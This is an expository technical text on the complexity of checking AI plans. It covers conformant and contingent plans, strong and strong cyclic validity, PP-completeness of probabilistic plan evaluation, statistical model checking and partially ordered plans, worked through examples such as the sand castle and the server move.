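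Testing a plan from a random sample of starting states cannot generally show that it works from all of them. Suppose there are thirty actions, and action i makes the goal u true if xᵢ is true. The plan that carries out all thirty fails from only one starting state, the one in which every xᵢ is false. A tester who tries a million starting states at random has less than one chance in a thousand of hitting it. A million successes are good evidence that failures are rare, but conformant validity requires that there be none.

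A little reasoning quickly finds the failure in this example, and reasoning can also show that a plan is valid without a list of runs. The argument that every package gets dunked and none is armed again takes one sentence and covers 2¹⁰⁰ cases. But no one has proved that every valid plan has such an argument that is short and quick to check. If every valid plan did, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, because each such formula translates into a valid plan. NP and coNP would then be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

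Liberatore (1997) proves in *Compilability of Domain Descriptions in the Language A* that an organisation checking many plans against the same domain model cannot, in general, convert the model once into a polynomial-size form that makes every later check fast. Like the other hardness results in this section, this one depends on an unproved conjecture, since every such check would be fast anyway if P equalled NP.

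The remedies from the coNP proof suggest why preparing the model in advance helps so little. Thirty variables allow 32,480 clauses of three literals on different variables, so one model can contain an action for each clause. Every formula made of these clauses is then a plan for that model, and a converted model that made all plans easy to check would also make all of these formulas easy to decide. The model only lists the available remedies, and the hard part, working out whether a combination of them covers every case, has to be done again for each plan.

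## Plans that branch on observations and uncertain outcomes

Suppose a patient has either infection A or infection B. Each has its own treatment, which cures patients with that infection and harms patients with the other. No conformant plan can work, because a plan with no treatment leaves the patient ill, and the first treatment in any other plan harms the patient in one of the two possible starting states. In the earlier blood-type example, giving both injections was safe only because neither did any harm. The doctor needs a test that distinguishes the infections and a plan that uses the result.

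In a contingent plan, the next action depends on what the agent has observed. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) defines a contingent plan recursively as the empty plan, an ordinary action followed by a contingent plan, or a sensing action followed by one contingent plan for each possible result. The doctor's plan is *test*, then *treat-A* if the result is A and *treat-B* if it is B.

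### Checking every branch

The goal is for the patient to be cured and unharmed. The test changes nothing about the patient, so a validator must simulate two runs.

| Infection | Test result | Action | Cured | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | *treat-A* | yes | no |
| B | B | *treat-B* | yes | no |

Both runs reach the goal, so the plan is valid. If the two treatments were swapped, both runs would fail. If the plan gave *treat-A* after either result, only the run with infection B would fail, but the plan would still be invalid.

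A branch that can never be reached does not affect whether a plan is valid. Tu and colleagues give the example of a security robot that must make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is closed, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. The robot should check the window and flip the lock only if it is unlocked. One of their plans also has a branch for an open window, in which the robot does nothing. That branch would not achieve the goal, but the plan is still valid because the window cannot be open.

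The number of runs can grow much faster than the plan. Suppose a doctor tests and treats k patients one at a time, each with infection A or B. Each extra patient adds one test and one two-way branch to the plan but doubles the number of runs. With twenty patients, the plan fits on a page and has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. The same plan drawn as a tree, with a separate branch for every sequence of results, has 2ᵏ leaves. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, note the same growth for any plan that lists an action for every possible sequence of past actions and observations.

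If every action has a single outcome, each starting state leads to exactly one run, however often the plan branches on observations. *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) uses the example of Mastermind, a game in which a codebreaker tries to identify a secret sequence of four colours chosen from six. After each guess, the codemaker reports how many colours are in the right position and how many are right but in the wrong position. A strategy can choose a different next guess for each answer. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 codes, so a validator can check any strategy by playing it against all of them. The strategy always identifies the code if no two codes produce the same sequence of answers.

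### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Now suppose the infection test sometimes gives an unclear result. The doctor could repeat it until the result is clear and then treat the patient accordingly. No fixed number of tests is certain to be enough, so whether this plan is valid depends on the standard of success. Pistore and Roveri (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, distinguish three:

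- A plan is weak if at least one run reaches the goal.
- A plan is strong if every run reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps.
- A plan is strong cyclic if every fair run eventually reaches the goal.

Giving *treat-A* without a test is a weak plan, while the original plan, with a test that always gives a clear result, is strong. Zanuttini and colleagues define a plan as strongly valid if there is a number t such that every run stops within t steps, takes each action only when it is applicable, and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. A run that reaches the goal but then continues and stops in a state that doesn't satisfy it counts as a failure.

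Repeating the test until the result is clear is a strong cyclic plan. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) introduced a formal definition of such trial-and-error plans. A run is fair if, whenever the agent takes the same action in the same situation infinitely often, each of the action's possible outcomes also occurs infinitely often. Nau puts this more simply in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, saying that a fair run does not stay in a cycle forever if some transition leads out of it. The doctor's plan fails only if every test from some point on is unclear, and no such run is fair.

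We can also define a strong cyclic plan without mentioning infinite runs, as Rintanen (2004) does in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* by requiring that no run ever reach a point from which success is impossible. In his probabilistic interpretation, such a plan reaches the goal with probability 1 if every possible outcome has a probability above zero each time. The exact probabilities don't affect whether the plan qualifies. A test that gives a clear result 1% of the time is as acceptable as one that does so 99% of the time, although the doctor would need a hundred attempts on average instead of about one.

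The fairness assumption can be false. Suppose the results are unclear because a substance in the patient's blood interferes with the test. Every repetition will then be unclear too, and the doctor will keep testing forever. If the domain model lists "clear" and "unclear" as possible outcomes of every test, the plan is still strong cyclic. The mistake is treating each test as a new chance of success when all of them depend on the same hidden fact.

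The modeller can correct this by adding a variable, *interference*, whose value is unknown at the start and which makes every test unclear if true. The plan can't succeed from a starting state in which *interference* is true, so it is no longer strong cyclic. Another remedy is to limit the number of attempts, for example by having the doctor test up to three times and then refer the patient to a specialist. If the goal counts a referral as success, this plan is strong and does not depend on fairness.

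The strong and strong cyclic standards are equivalent for plans without loops, because every run of such a plan stops, and a run that stops without reaching the goal can't reach it later.

### Why loop-free plans stay in coNP

Lang and Zanuttini point out in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* that validating a loop-free plan against the strong standard is in coNP. This bound assumes that the plan's conditions refer to values the agent can read directly, such as a test result, and, as with conformant plans, that each action is easy to simulate. Conditions about what the agent knows can require much more work to evaluate.

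As before, a single failing run is a short counterexample, given by a starting state and the outcome of each action. Each line of a loop-free plan of size s is executed at most once, so a run has at most s steps. A checker replays the run, using the observed values to choose the branch at each condition, and can ignore the plan's other branches, however many there are.

Suppose the doctor with twenty patients has only twelve doses of the treatment for infection A. The plan fails if thirteen or more patients have that infection, which happens in 137,980 of the 1,048,576 runs. To refute the plan, a critic only has to write down twenty letters, at least thirteen of them A. The checker follows the plan for those patients and finds no dose left for the thirteenth patient with infection A.

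Validation is also coNP-hard, because a conformant plan is a contingent plan that never branches. It remains hard even if the agent can see everything. To show this, we can adapt the earlier proof, which translates a list of clauses C₁, …, Cₘ over variables x₁, …, xₙ into a plan. The x variables again start with arbitrary values, but now the agent can see them all. The only action is *set-u*, which makes u true and has no conditional effects. The plan has one line for each clause: "if every literal of Cⱼ is false, do *set-u*". The goal is u, which is false at the start.

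As in the earlier proof, the plan is valid exactly when the clauses are unsatisfiable. Carrying out the plan is easy, because the agent observes one assignment and evaluates m simple conditions. But the validator runs before any observations have reduced the uncertainty, so it has to decide whether the plan works for all 2ⁿ assignments.

### Adding loops

A plan with loops can run for much longer than its own length, so a failing run may no longer be a short counterexample. Lang and Zanuttini give an upper limit on the length of a run when the policy always terminates. Suppose a policy of size s uses n yes/no variables, including any it uses as memory. A configuration consists of the current position in the policy and the values of the variables, so there are at most s × 2ⁿ configurations. A run that lasts any longer must repeat one, and the same outcomes could then keep it looping forever.

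This makes it possible to check a looping policy with a polynomial amount of memory. The policy is strong unless some starting configuration can lead to one of the following:

- a configuration in which the next action is inapplicable
- a configuration in which the policy stops without having reached the goal
- a configuration that can lead back to itself.

To check whether the policy is strong cyclic, the validator instead looks for a reachable configuration from which no successful stop is reachable.

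All these tests check whether one configuration can reach another, which the halving method described earlier for plan existence can determine in polynomial memory. The validator can go through the configurations one at a time instead of storing the whole list. A policy of 100 lines with 30 variables has up to about 10¹¹ configurations, but each takes only 37 bits to store. The check may still take an impractical amount of time.

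Saribatur (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action*, proves that verifying the correctness of a policy is PSPACE-complete when the policy chooses a target from the current state and calls a planner to work out how to reach it.

The Turing machine construction used earlier for plan existence gives the same lower bound for simple looping policies. We can merge its actions into a single action, *step*, which has a conditional effect for each original action and moves the machine forward once. The policy "repeat *step* until the machine accepts" is valid exactly when the machine accepts its input, so validating looping policies is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Together with the polynomial-memory check, this makes validation PSPACE-complete under both the strong and the strong cyclic standard.

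The planning problem in this proof involves no uncertainty, since the machine has one starting state, each step has one outcome, and the agent can see every variable. Simulating the policy would eventually show whether it works, as it does for a sequence of actions in a fully known world. But the simulation may take exponentially many steps, because this one-line policy, unlike a sequence, doesn't have to list every step.

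### Policies written as tables

When the agent can see the complete state at every step, a policy can be a table with one row for each state the agent might encounter. Checking such a table takes polynomial time, even if actions have uncertain outcomes, as long as the domain model lists the possible starting states and each action's possible outcomes individually. This condition is needed because a short formula could represent exponentially many states or outcomes.

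In this version of the server move, *copy* may fail and leave everything as it was:

| Row | State | Action | Possible next rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *old-on, data-safe* | *start* | 2 |
| 2 | *old-on, new-on, data-safe* | *copy* | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | *old-on, new-on, copied, data-safe* | *retire* | 4 |
| 4 | *new-on, copied, retired, data-safe* | stop | none |

The validator first runs a closure test, which checks that the policy always has an instruction to follow. Every starting state must have a row. The action in each row must be applicable in that row's state, and every state it can lead to must also have a row. Only rows for goal states may contain "stop". If the table has rows that no run can reach, the validator can find and discard them by searching forward from the starting states.

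The reachability test then works backwards from the goal:

1. Mark every row whose state satisfies the goal.
2. Mark any row whose action can lead to at least one marked row.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more rows can be marked.
4. Accept the policy as strong cyclic if every row is marked.

In the example, the validator marks row 4, then rows 3, 2 and 1, so the policy is strong cyclic. To test whether it is strong, the validator changes step 2 to mark a row only if all its possible next rows are marked. It then marks rows 4 and 3 but not row 2, because a failed copy leads back to row 2 itself. Row 1 also stays unmarked, so the policy is not strong.

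The stricter rule works because a marked row guarantees success within a fixed number of steps, whatever the outcomes. An unmarked row has at least one unmarked possible successor, so some sequence of outcomes can keep the run among unmarked rows forever.

The two tests catch different faults. Suppose a failed copy can also fill the new machine's disk. If the table has no row for a full disk, the policy fails the closure test. If we add a row that tells the technicians to try *copy* again, but every attempt with a full disk fails and leaves it full, the table is closed. The new row can never be marked, though, so the policy is not strong cyclic. It is still weak, because the first copy might succeed.

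A table with R rows and at most b outcomes per action has at most R × b transitions. If the validator keeps a list of the rows that can lead to each row, it can run the reachability test in time roughly proportional to the number of transitions. A table with a million rows and two outcomes per action has two million transitions, which a computer can process quickly.

This method depends on the agent seeing the complete state. If some facts are hidden, two states may look the same to the agent, so it can't choose a different row for each. A table could instead have a row for each belief state, but there can be far more belief states than states. Five yes/no variables allow 32 states and 2³² − 1 nonempty belief states, more than four billion.

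Uncertain outcomes alone, then, do not make validation intractable. A table of states is easy to check relative to its length, but it may be enormous. Suppose the doctor can see which infection each of twenty patients has and treats them in turn. A program needs twenty lines of the form "if this patient has A, give *treat-A*, otherwise give *treat-B*". A table needs a row for every combination of infections at every stage, or 21 × 2²⁰ (about 22 million) rows. With fifty patients, the program grows to only fifty lines, but the table grows to more than 10¹⁶ rows, which is too many to write down even though checking them would still count as efficient.

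## Computing a plan's probability of success

So far, a valid plan has been one that reaches the goal in every run, or at least every fair run, but many useful plans fail occasionally. If the domain model gives probabilities for the starting states and for each action's outcomes, a reviewer can instead ask how likely the plan is to succeed.

Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of a robot that has to pick up a block. The robot succeeds 95% of the time if its gripper is dry and 50% of the time if it is wet, and the gripper is wet with probability 0.3. Picking up the block straight away therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. The robot can also try to dry the gripper first, which works 80% of the time. Trying to dry it first raises the probability of a dry gripper to 0.94 and the probability of success to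 0.923. If the user requires a success probability of at least 0.9, only the second plan is good enough.

Goldsmith and colleagues define plan evaluation as deciding, given a domain model, a plan and a threshold θ (theta), whether the plan reaches the goal with probability at least θ. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The plan's probability of success is the sum of these products over all runs that reach the goal.

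### The sand-castle example

Goldsmith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model of building a sand castle. It has two variables, *moat* and *castle*, which are both false at the start, and the goal is *castle*. There are two actions:

- *Dig-moat* produces a moat with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing.
- *Erect-castle* without a moat produces a castle with probability 1/4 and otherwise changes nothing. With a moat, it produces a castle with probability 1/2, changes nothing with probability 1/4, and makes the moat collapse with probability 1/4.

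To evaluate the plan *dig-moat, dig-moat, erect-castle*, a validator can keep track of the probability of each state and update it after every action.

| After | No moat, no castle | Moat, no castle | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *dig-moat* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *dig-moat* | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| *erect-castle* | 3/8 | 3/16 | 7/16 |

The plan succeeds with probability 7/16, or 0.4375.

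A conditional plan does slightly better. The builder digs until there is a moat or three attempts have failed, then tries to erect the castle. There is a moat by then with probability 7/8, so the plan succeeds with probability 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 15/32, or 0.46875. It also takes less digging, 1.75 attempts on average. With θ = 0.45, the conditional plan passes and the fixed sequence fails.

The table has one number for every state that the plan might have reached. Four states are easy to handle, but Kushmerick and colleagues note that in some domains the number of states with nonzero probability grows exponentially with the length of the plan. After thirty actions that each set a different variable by a coin flip, there are more than a billion possible states. Kushmerick and colleagues compare four evaluation methods and find that exploiting the structure of a problem can greatly reduce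 the work, although no known method is efficient in every domain.

### The proof of PP-completeness

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that plan evaluation is PP-complete for sequences and for loop-free conditional plans, if the model is factored.

The hardness proof reduces from MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether at least half the assignments satisfy a given formula. As in the coNP proof for conformant plans, the formula has clauses C₁, …, Cₘ over variables x₁, …, xₙ, and action j makes a variable u true if every literal of Cⱼ is false. This time all variables start false and the goal is for u to be false. The plan begins with an extra action, *randomise*, which sets each xᵢ by an independent fair coin flip.

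After *randomise*, each of the 2ⁿ assignments has probability 1/2ⁿ. Actions 1 to m then test the assignment, and u stays false exactly when every clause is true. The plan therefore succeeds with probability

(number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ,

which is at least 1/2 exactly when the answer to the MAJSAT question is yes. The original proof is even more compact: its plan repeats a single action twice, first to draw the assignment and then to test the whole formula.

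For example, suppose the clauses are (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃). If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can have either value. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ can have either value. Four of the eight assignments therefore satisfy both clauses, so the plan succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. It passes if the threshold is "at least 1/2" but fails if it is "more than 1/2". *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, a longer journal version by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, uses "more than 1/2". The problem is PP-complete with either threshold.

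To show that plan evaluation is in PP, we turn it into a question about equally likely cases. Suppose every probability in the model is a binary fraction with at most b digits. We can then split each step into 2ᵇ equally likely branches, several of which may have the same outcome. A plan of h steps has 2ᵇʰ branches, and we ask whether a large enough share of them succeed. In the sand-castle model, the probabilities are multiples of 1/4, so b = 2 and the three-step plan has 4³ = 64 branches, of which 28 succeed.

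PP uses a threshold of 1/2, whereas θ can be any fraction. We correct for this by adding dummy branches. If there are N branches and θ is 3/4, we add N/2 branches that always fail. Then at least 3/4 of the original branches succeed exactly when at least half of all the branches do. If θ is below 1/2, we add branches that always succeed instead.

Two of the earlier standards are special cases. A loop-free plan succeeds with probability 1 exactly when it is strong, and checking this is in coNP because one failing run refutes the claim. It succeeds with probability above 0 exactly when it is weak, and checking this is in NP because one successful run proves the claim. For thresholds between these extremes, one run is generally not enough to prove or refute the claim. If a plan has 2³⁰ equally likely runs and its author claims a success rate of at least 90%, refuting the claim by listing failing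 runs would take more than 107 million of them.

### From a threshold to an exact probability

The exact probability of success is the number of successful branches divided by the total number of branches. Counting the successful branches is in #P. It is also #P-hard, because in the plan from the MAJSAT proof, the number of successful branches equals the number of satisfying assignments.

Binary search can recover the exact probability from threshold questions. For the three-step sand-castle plan, the answers to whether the probability is at least 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16 are no, yes, yes and yes. The probability is a multiple of 1/64, so answers of no for 15/32 and 29/64 leave 7/16 as the only possibility. A planner that has already done the count can also prove the result to a reviewer with the sum-check protocol, an interactive proof.

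The hardness of threshold questions depends on seemingly minor details of the formula. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, prove that if no clause has more than some fixed number of literals, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least half of the assignments, or any other fixed fraction, satisfy the formula. Researchers had widely assumed that this restricted problem was as hard as the general one, and several papers had stated this as fact.

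Part of the reason is that a clause with three literals on different variables is true for only 7/8 of assignments. If a formula contains six such clauses that share no variables, at most (7/8)⁶ ≈ 45% of assignments satisfy all six, so the answer is no regardless of the other clauses. Otherwise, every clause must contain one of a small set of variables, and the algorithm can exploit this overlap. Similarly, if a plan has six independent steps that must all succeed, and each fails with probability 1/8, a reviewer can reject a claimed success rate of 50% without checking the rest of the plan.

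Plan evaluation is still not easy in general, even if every action's effects depend on at most three variables, because the user chooses θ. Akmal and Williams point out that the problem is still PP-complete for three-literal clauses if the required number of satisfying assignments is part of the input. If clauses can have up to four literals, the "at least half" question also becomes PP-complete again when a single clause of unlimited length is added.

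### Plans with loops

A plan with loops can have infinitely many runs, so a validator can't simply add up their probabilities one by one. It can instead write an equation for the probability of success from each configuration. Suppose the sand-castle builder digs until there is a moat, then keeps trying to erect the castle until it either stands or the moat collapses. Digging eventually produces a moat with probability 1. If p is the probability of success once there is a moat, then

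p = 1/2 + (1/4)p,

because an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and leaves the builder in the same position with probability 1/4. The solution is p = 2/3.

In general there is one equation for each pair of plan position and world state. A factored model can have exponentially many of these equations, but Littman and colleagues show that a validator can answer the threshold question using polynomial memory. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, by the same Turing machine argument as for looping policies, so evaluating looping plans is PSPACE-complete.

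The hard cases in that argument involve no chance, so the plan succeeds with probability 1 or 0, and even a very rough estimate would be enough to tell which.

### Plans that leave the order open

A partially ordered plan fixes the order of some steps and leaves the rest open. Littman and colleagues give a sand-castle plan with three digs and two attempts to erect the castle, in which at least two digs must come before each attempt. For instance, the plan may start with one dig, followed by two strands, each with a dig and then an attempt. The builder can interleave the strands in six ways. In four of them, all three digs come first, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.65625. In the other two, the last dig comes between the attempts, and the probability rises slightly to 0.671875 because that dig can replace a moat that collapsed during the first attempt.

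The plan's probability of success depends on what the open order means. Under the optimistic reading, it is the probability for the best order, 0.671875, which makes sense if someone will pick that order before work begins. Under the pessimistic reading, it is the probability for the worst order, 0.65625, which makes sense if the builder may choose any order. Under the average reading, it is the mean over all six orders, about 0.6615.

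Littman and colleagues obtain the following results for evaluating each kind of plan:

| Plan | Factored model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence or loop-free conditional plan | PP-complete | PL-complete |
| Looping plan | PSPACE-complete | PL-complete |
| Partially ordered, optimistic | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Partially ordered, average | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Partially ordered, pessimistic | coNPᴾᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

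PL is the counterpart of PP for machines with logarithmic memory, and it lies inside P. NPᴾᴾ contains questions about whether some choice makes the answer to a PP question yes, and coNPᴾᴾ contains questions about whether every choice does. In factored models, finding a sequence of actions of limited size that meets the threshold for probability of success is NPᴾᴾ-complete.

When the model lists every state, the validator can easily evaluate a sequence with a table like the one for the sand castle. For a loop, it solves a system of linear equations, one per configuration, in time polynomial in the number of equations. Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* uses the same approach to find a policy's long-run average reward. For factored models, his method first writes out all the states, so it takes exponential time.

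Partially ordered plans can be hard to evaluate even in a flat model, because the number of possible orders can be exponential. The proof for the optimistic reading again starts from a formula, here with n variables and m clauses. For each variable in turn, the plan has one step that sets it to true and one that sets it to false. These steps can come in either order, and only the first counts, so the 2ⁿ orders correspond to the 2ⁿ assignments. At the start, one of the m clauses is selected at random, and the plan succeeds if the assignment satisfies that clause. Each state only has to record the selected clause, which variable comes next and whether the clause is satisfied yet, so the model has few enough states to list.

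An order that corresponds to an assignment satisfying every clause succeeds with probability 1. Any other order fails for at least one of the m clauses, so its probability of success is at most 1 − 1/m. Deciding whether any order succeeds with probability greater than 1 − 1/m is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

In a factored model, the average reading is the easiest of the three. Choosing an order at random only adds another random event to the run, so the validator still has a single counting problem. The optimistic and pessimistic readings require it to search through the orders and solve a counting problem for each. In a flat model, where each order is easy to evaluate, the average reading is at least as hard as the other two, because the validator has to add up the results for all the orders, whereas one good or bad order can settle the other readings.

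### Estimating the probability by simulation

A reviewer who does not need the exact probability can estimate it by simulating the plan many times and counting the successes. In each run, the simulator follows the plan, draws each outcome with the probability given in the model, and stores only the current state. Researchers who check probabilistic systems call this method statistical model checking.

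Suppose a plan's true probability of success is p, and a fraction p̂ of k independent runs succeed. Hoeffding's inequality, which for probabilities is also known as the Okamoto bound, limits the chance of a misleading result:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

With k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs, the chance that the estimated probability of success is off by more than ε is at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 18,445 runs. The formula does not depend on the number of states or the length of the plan, so that many runs are enough whether the model has four states or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

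The number of runs needed grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the number of runs, to about 38,000. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. Estimates within 0.01 are enough to rank the first two sand-castle plans correctly, since their probabilities of success differ by about 0.03. The best and worst orders of the partially ordered plan differ by less than 0.016, so ranking them reliably takes about 30,000 runs each.

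Hoeffding's inequality is simple but requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the distribution of the number of successes. This interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence.

They also found that many simulation tools give weaker guarantees than advertised. Of eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default. Of ten that let the user choose the precision instead, only two did, and both use Hoeffding's bound to fix the number of runs in advance. Most of the other eight keep sampling until the estimate seems precise enough, but a lucky start can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If the first ten runs all succeed, the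 textbook formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero, and a tool that relied on it would stop and report that success is certain.

Sampling doesn't contradict the PP-completeness result, because it cannot reliably decide cases very close to the threshold. Suppose a formula has thirty variables, and one fewer than half of its possible assignments satisfy it. The plan from the MAJSAT proof then misses the threshold of 1/2 by less than one part in a billion. By Hoeffding's inequality, a reviewer would need more than 8 × 10¹⁸ runs to detect the shortfall, whereas there are only about a billion assignments to check.

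For most practical purposes, a plan that succeeds 89.9999999% of the time is as good as one that succeeds 90%. A reviewer can therefore accept the plan if the whole confidence interval is above θ, reject it if the whole interval is below θ, and otherwise leave the question open or collect more runs. Budde and colleagues also describe the sequential probability ratio test, which decides after each run whether to continue. Its user must specify a range around θ in which a wrong answer is acceptable.

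Simulation also requires a model with correct probabilities. If the model lists an action's possible outcomes or the possible starting states without their probabilities, there is no basis for setting how often the simulator chooses each one. Budde and colleagues note that a tool would have to analyse each possible starting state separately, which removes the advantage of simulation if there are exponentially many. If the model's probabilities are wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

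Every run must also end within a reasonable time, which loop-free plans always do. A looping plan may run for exponentially many steps, as in the PSPACE-hardness proof, or get stuck in a cycle that never reaches the goal. Budde and colleagues point out that detecting such a cycle can require the simulator to remember every state it has visited, which removes one of the main advantages of sampling.

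Sampling has another limit when plans are partially ordered. A simulator that draws a random order for each run can estimate the average reading, but that estimate is a poor guide to the pessimistic reading, because one bad order among millions hardly affects the average.

### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is acceptable for checking whether a plan works about 90% of the time, but it is too large for checking that a plan fails no more than once in a million runs. Estimating the failure rate to within one in a million using Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.8 trillion runs.

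Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes fewer runs if none of them fails. If the plan fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in k runs is (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 10⁻⁶, this falls to 5% at about 3 million runs. After 3 million runs without a failure, a reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Those runs take less than an hour at a millisecond each, or about five weeks at a second each.

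Even an acceptable plan may not pass this test. A plan that fails once in two million runs meets the requirement, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million. To have a 95% chance of passing, a plan would have to fail less than once in about 58 million runs. Very rare failures can also make sampling slower than an exhaustive check. The conformant plan with thirty hidden variables that failed from one starting state had a failure probability of 1/2³⁰. Ruling out that failure rate takes about 3.2 billion random runs, three times the number of starting states.

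Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a plan fails only if two independent faults occur, each with probability 0.001, so its failure rate is one in a million. The simulator raises both probabilities to 1/2, and about a quarter of its runs fail. Each fault occurs 500 times too often, so each failing run counts as only 1/500², or 1/250,000, of a failure. The estimate is about 1/4 × 1/250,000, which is one in a million, and 10,000 runs usually estimate the failure rate to within about 4%.

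This works only if the person setting up the simulation knows which faults to make more common. If an unrelated fault also makes the plan fail once in a million runs, and the simulator leaves that fault at its normal rate, 10,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be about half the true failure rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. The corrected counts can also vary enormously, so error bounds for ordinary success counts do not automatically apply. Budde and colleagues leave extending their guarantees to rare-event simulation for future work.

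Approximate model counting uses a solver for logical formulas instead of random runs. An engineer writes a formula whose satisfying assignments are the plan's failing runs. The counter then adds random parity constraints, each of which fixes whether the number of true variables in a random set is even or odd. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining assignments. If there are a thousand failing runs, about ten constraints leave one, so the number of constraints needed to remove nearly all the failing runs gives an estimate of how many there were.

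The counter can repeat this with different constraints to estimate the number of failing runs to within a chosen percentage. The precision is relative to the number of failures, so the method suits rare failures much better than plain sampling does. The solver can find a single failing run among 2³⁰ by analyzing the formula, whereas sampling would have to hit it by chance. But each call must solve an instance of satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so the method is fast only on formulas the solver handles well.

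## How the way a plan is written changes the cost of checking it

A validator that simulates the one-line policy "repeat *step* until the machine accepts" does the same work as it would if the plan listed every step. Some other changes of notation reduce the work by letting a validator check a vast number of runs almost at once, while others add work by requiring reasoning that a longer plan would have made unnecessary.

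### Plans that leave the order open

Suppose technicians have to move records from ten old machines to ten new ones. Each move consists of *start*, *copy* and *retire*, in that order, but the moves don't affect one another, so the plan doesn't specify how to interleave them. The thirty steps can come in 30!/6¹⁰ orders, more than 10²⁴. A partially ordered plan like this is valid if the technicians can carry out the steps in every permitted order and reach the goal each time.

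Nebel and Bäckström prove that validation takes polynomial time if no action has a conditional effect. The server move meets this condition if we make *copied* a precondition of *retire*, instead of saying that *retire* destroys the data when *copied* is false. For every precondition p of every step e, the validator checks three things:

1. Either p holds at the start, or some step that must come before e makes it true.
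2. No step that could come either before or after e makes p false.
3. If a step that must come before e makes p false, another step that must come between the two makes it true again.

The validator treats the goal as the precondition of an extra step at the end. Checking each precondition of a k-step plan takes about k² comparisons, or about 900 for the thirty-step plan.

Nebel and Bäckström call a plan coherent if every step can be carried out in every permitted order. They prove that a plan is coherent exactly when all its preconditions pass these checks. This holds even though the checks look circular, because they assume that the technicians can carry out the step that is supposed to make p true.

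To see why the assumption is safe, suppose all the checks pass but some order fails. Let e be the first step in that order that can't be carried out, and let p be a precondition of e that is false when e is reached. Every earlier step was carried out as intended, so by check 1, p was true at some point before e. Some step between that point and e must have made p false. By check 2, the last step to do so must come before e in every permitted order, and by check 3, another step then makes p true again before e. So p is true when e is reached, which is a contradiction.

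A failed check also identifies an order that doesn't work. If the plan didn't specify the order of *copy* and *retire* for one of the machines, *retire* could come immediately before *copy* and shut down the old machine that *copy* needs.

Predicting the outcome of a partially ordered set of events is much harder. Suppose a parcel is at depot V, and six couriers each make one trip: V to W, V to X, W to X, W to Y, X to Y, and Y to Z. A courier takes the parcel if it is at the depot where the trip begins, and otherwise travels without it. The schedule requires only that the trip from X to Y come before the one from V to X, and that the trip from W to Y come before the one from V to W. The parcel can end up at Z, but in only 2 of the 180 permitted orders, both of which take it through W, X and Y.

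Nebel and Bäckström prove that deciding whether a fact holds in some order of the events is NP-complete, even though each event only replaces one fact with another. For example, if each event is a trip that moves a parcel, each ordering rule prevents the parcel from using both trips in a particular pair, and finding a route that avoids a list of forbidden pairs is NP-complete. Deciding whether a fact holds in every order is coNP-complete.

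If the schedule were a plan in which every courier had to carry the parcel, a validator would reject it immediately, because the trip from X to Y could come first, when the parcel is still at V. This stricter standard makes validation easier than prediction here. A validator can stop as soon as it finds a step that might fail, but predicting where the parcel ends up requires working out what happens after a courier travels without it.

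Deciding whether at least one order of a plan works is also hard. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, show that it is NP-hard to decide whether some permitted order can be carried out and makes a given fact true. They corrected an influential paper by David Chapman, which had treated "true in some order" as a mere rewording of "true in every order". A validator can check "every order" one precondition at a time, because if each precondition holds in every order, they all do. This method fails for "some order" because each precondition may hold in a different order, and there may be no single order in which they all hold.

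Conditional effects make validation coNP-complete, even with one known starting state. We can show this by adapting the earlier proof for conformant plans, in which actions 1 to m make a variable u true if any clause of a formula is false. The plan now begins with two steps for each variable xᵢ, one setting it to true and one setting it to false, which can run in either order. The later step determines the value, so the permitted orders cover all 2ⁿ assignments. The plan therefore makes u true under every order exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

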